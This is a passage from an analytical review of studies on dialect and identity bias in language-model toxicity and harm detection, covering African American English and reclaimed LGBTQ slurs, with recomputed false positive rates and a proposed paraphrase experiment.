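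The effects on tone were very small. On a measure based on probabilities from 0 to 1, answers were 0.005 less negative when the user stated a Black identity and 0.006 more negative when the user wrote in AAE, each compared with the corresponding White condition. The directions fit Hofmann's finding that explicit mentions of race make models' output more guarded. But Haq and Saldías studied replies to a user and did not ask the models to judge text, so their results don't show whether naming an author's group lowers toxicity ratings.

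*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the speaker's identity changes how harmful people judge reclaimed LGBTQ slurs to be. The researchers made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and filled them with different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged whether each post would be harmful coming from a member of the group the slur targets, and whether it would be harmful coming from an outsider. They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful from a group member and 82.4% harmful from an outsider.

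The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral to score the posts. They tried a basic prompt, a prompt that added "An ingroup member wrote the following post", and a prompt that also included four worked examples with explanations. They report precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful posts that the model flags). With *h* for the share of posts that are harmful, these give the false positive rate:

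$$\text{FPR} = \text{recall} \times \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt, the estimated false positive rate is 0.97 × (0.155/0.845) × (0.82/0.18), or about 81%. The table gives this estimate for each of the three models on posts by in-group authors.

| Model | Harmless posts flagged, basic prompt | Harmless posts flagged, with examples | Harmful posts missed, basic prompt | Harmful posts missed, with examples |
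|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 37% | 3% | 10% |
| LLaMA-2 | 70% | 21% | 10% | 22% |
| Mistral | 38% | 11% | 35% | 72% |

Stating the author's identity without examples reduced false positives for GPT-3.5 and Mistral but raised LLaMA-2's false positive rate to about 77%. The worked examples helped GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 much more, but mostly led Mistral to flag fewer posts of every kind.

The models had the relevant facts. Every prompt defined harm, and most of the criteria, such as using a slur pejoratively, applied only to outsiders. A model that knew the author was in-group could have judged most posts harmless by following the definition. LLaMA-2's errors therefore look like a failure to apply a rule, which more information about the community wouldn't necessarily fix.

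Dorn and colleagues also report that the models did worst on posts whose wording showed that the author belonged to the group, such as posts with "us". That conclusion depends on their measure, F1, which combines precision and recall and tends to fall when harmful posts are rare. The recall figures for these 464 posts are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so only about 15 posts can have been harmful. On that basis, GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt flagged roughly 60% of the harmless ones, compared with 81% for in-group posts overall, so the wording may have helped the model a little. These models are now old, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

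### Giving a model the community's conventions

*Policy Over Purpose*, the 2026 audit of reclaimed slurs, also tested whether explanations help. It gave the models a basic task description, then a second prompt that defined reclaimed use as "an expression of pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity" and contrasted it with derogatory use. Workers in the priming experiment received similar information about conventions.

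The definitions brought GPT-4o's and Gemma 2's labels closer to the community's but moved Llama 3's and WildChat's further away. More of Llama 3's and WildChat's changes were wrong for the n-word than for the other slurs. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. GPT-4o was the only general-purpose model to do better than that, and it did so only with the definitions.

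ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, seemed to gain the most when the researchers added to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and the researchers attribute the gain to general leniency. The larger fall for reclaimed uses may reflect some real improvement, though it could also mean that those scores started higher. The priming experiment is open to a similar doubt because it lacks ratings of White-aligned tweets.

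A model can evidently restate a convention without using it to choose a label, so its written reasons may not explain its decision. Models given the definitions repeated words from them whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the second prompt, became the most distinctive word in the models' reasons for calling uses of the n-word derogatory.

Model errors don't explain all of the disagreement. The majority vote of the annotators Chance and colleagues recruited was treated as the correct answer, but agreement among those annotators was only 0.06 across all questions about the n-word.

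Of these studies, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) most closely follows the 2019 priming experiment, but it tests models on exam questions. It cites Sap and colleagues as an inspiration for prompts that tell a model to recognise the dialect or consider its cultural context. With the dialect prompt, GPT-4 answered 74.8% of questions correctly in AAE and 81.7% in standard English. The prompts narrowed the gap, partly by slightly lowering accuracy in standard English, but about seven percentage points remained. The right answers to exam questions don't depend on anyone's attitude to AAE, so this gap is more likely than a toxicity gap to come from trouble understanding the dialect.

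### When a model can paraphrase AAE but rates it lower

If a model correctly paraphrases "I saw his ass yesterday" as "I saw him yesterday" but still labels the first toxic and the second harmless, a failure to understand the first sentence can't explain the false positive.

Hofmann and colleagues found that, on average, larger models predicted the words of AAE texts better than smaller models did, but associated AAE speakers with negative stereotypes more strongly. Predicting words is only a rough measure of understanding, and the researchers didn't check whether the models understood the particular tweets that produced the stereotypes.

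In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten varieties of English, including AAE, evaluate replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to messages in their own variety. When both models were instructed to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's but 18% more stereotyping. The imitation could account for part of the increase, because a model that imitates a dialect more fluently may also caricature it more.

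Other evidence suggests that models' knowledge of AAE is patchy. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three models write interviews and tweets in AAE and compared the results with real ones. The models often used AAE grammar too rarely or in the wrong places. Llama 3 used habitual "be" only 14% as often as people did. Someone can read a dialect well without being able to write it, but these results and the exam questions make it unsafe to assume that a generally fluent model has understood an AAE sentence.

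Even if a model clearly paraphrased a post correctly and still labeled it toxic, that would be weak evidence about human annotators, because a model learns from many people at once. It could learn what "his ass" means from AAE speakers' own posts, and learn that the phrase is offensive from labels or complaints by people who had misread it. The model would then paraphrase the phrase correctly and rate it harshly, even though none of the people it learned from did both. Hofmann and colleagues point to online parodies of AAE as another possible source of harsh ratings, since these could teach a model to associate the dialect with ignorance or rudeness. That would resemble the identity-term error, which can arise even when every label is correct.

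One advantage of models as test subjects is that, unlike a person who has already read a gloss, a model can rate the same tweet again without knowing it. A developer can use a separate conversation for each version of the gloss experiment proposed earlier, which removes differences between raters from the comparison.

The developer could also have the model paraphrase each tweet in standard English, ask AAE speakers to check the paraphrase, and have the model rate it in a new conversation. The difference between the two ratings shows how much the original wording adds once the meaning is right:

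$$\text{effect of wording} = \text{rating of the AAE tweet} - \text{rating of the correct paraphrase}$$

If giving the model a gloss of the tweet shrinks this difference, the model probably wasn't using the tweet's meaning when it rated it, even though it could produce that meaning on request. If the difference shrinks only when the model is told the author's race, the cause may be the training that makes models cautious about explicit mentions of race. The model could then return to its old ratings for AAE tweets that come without information about the author, as most tweets in a moderation system do.
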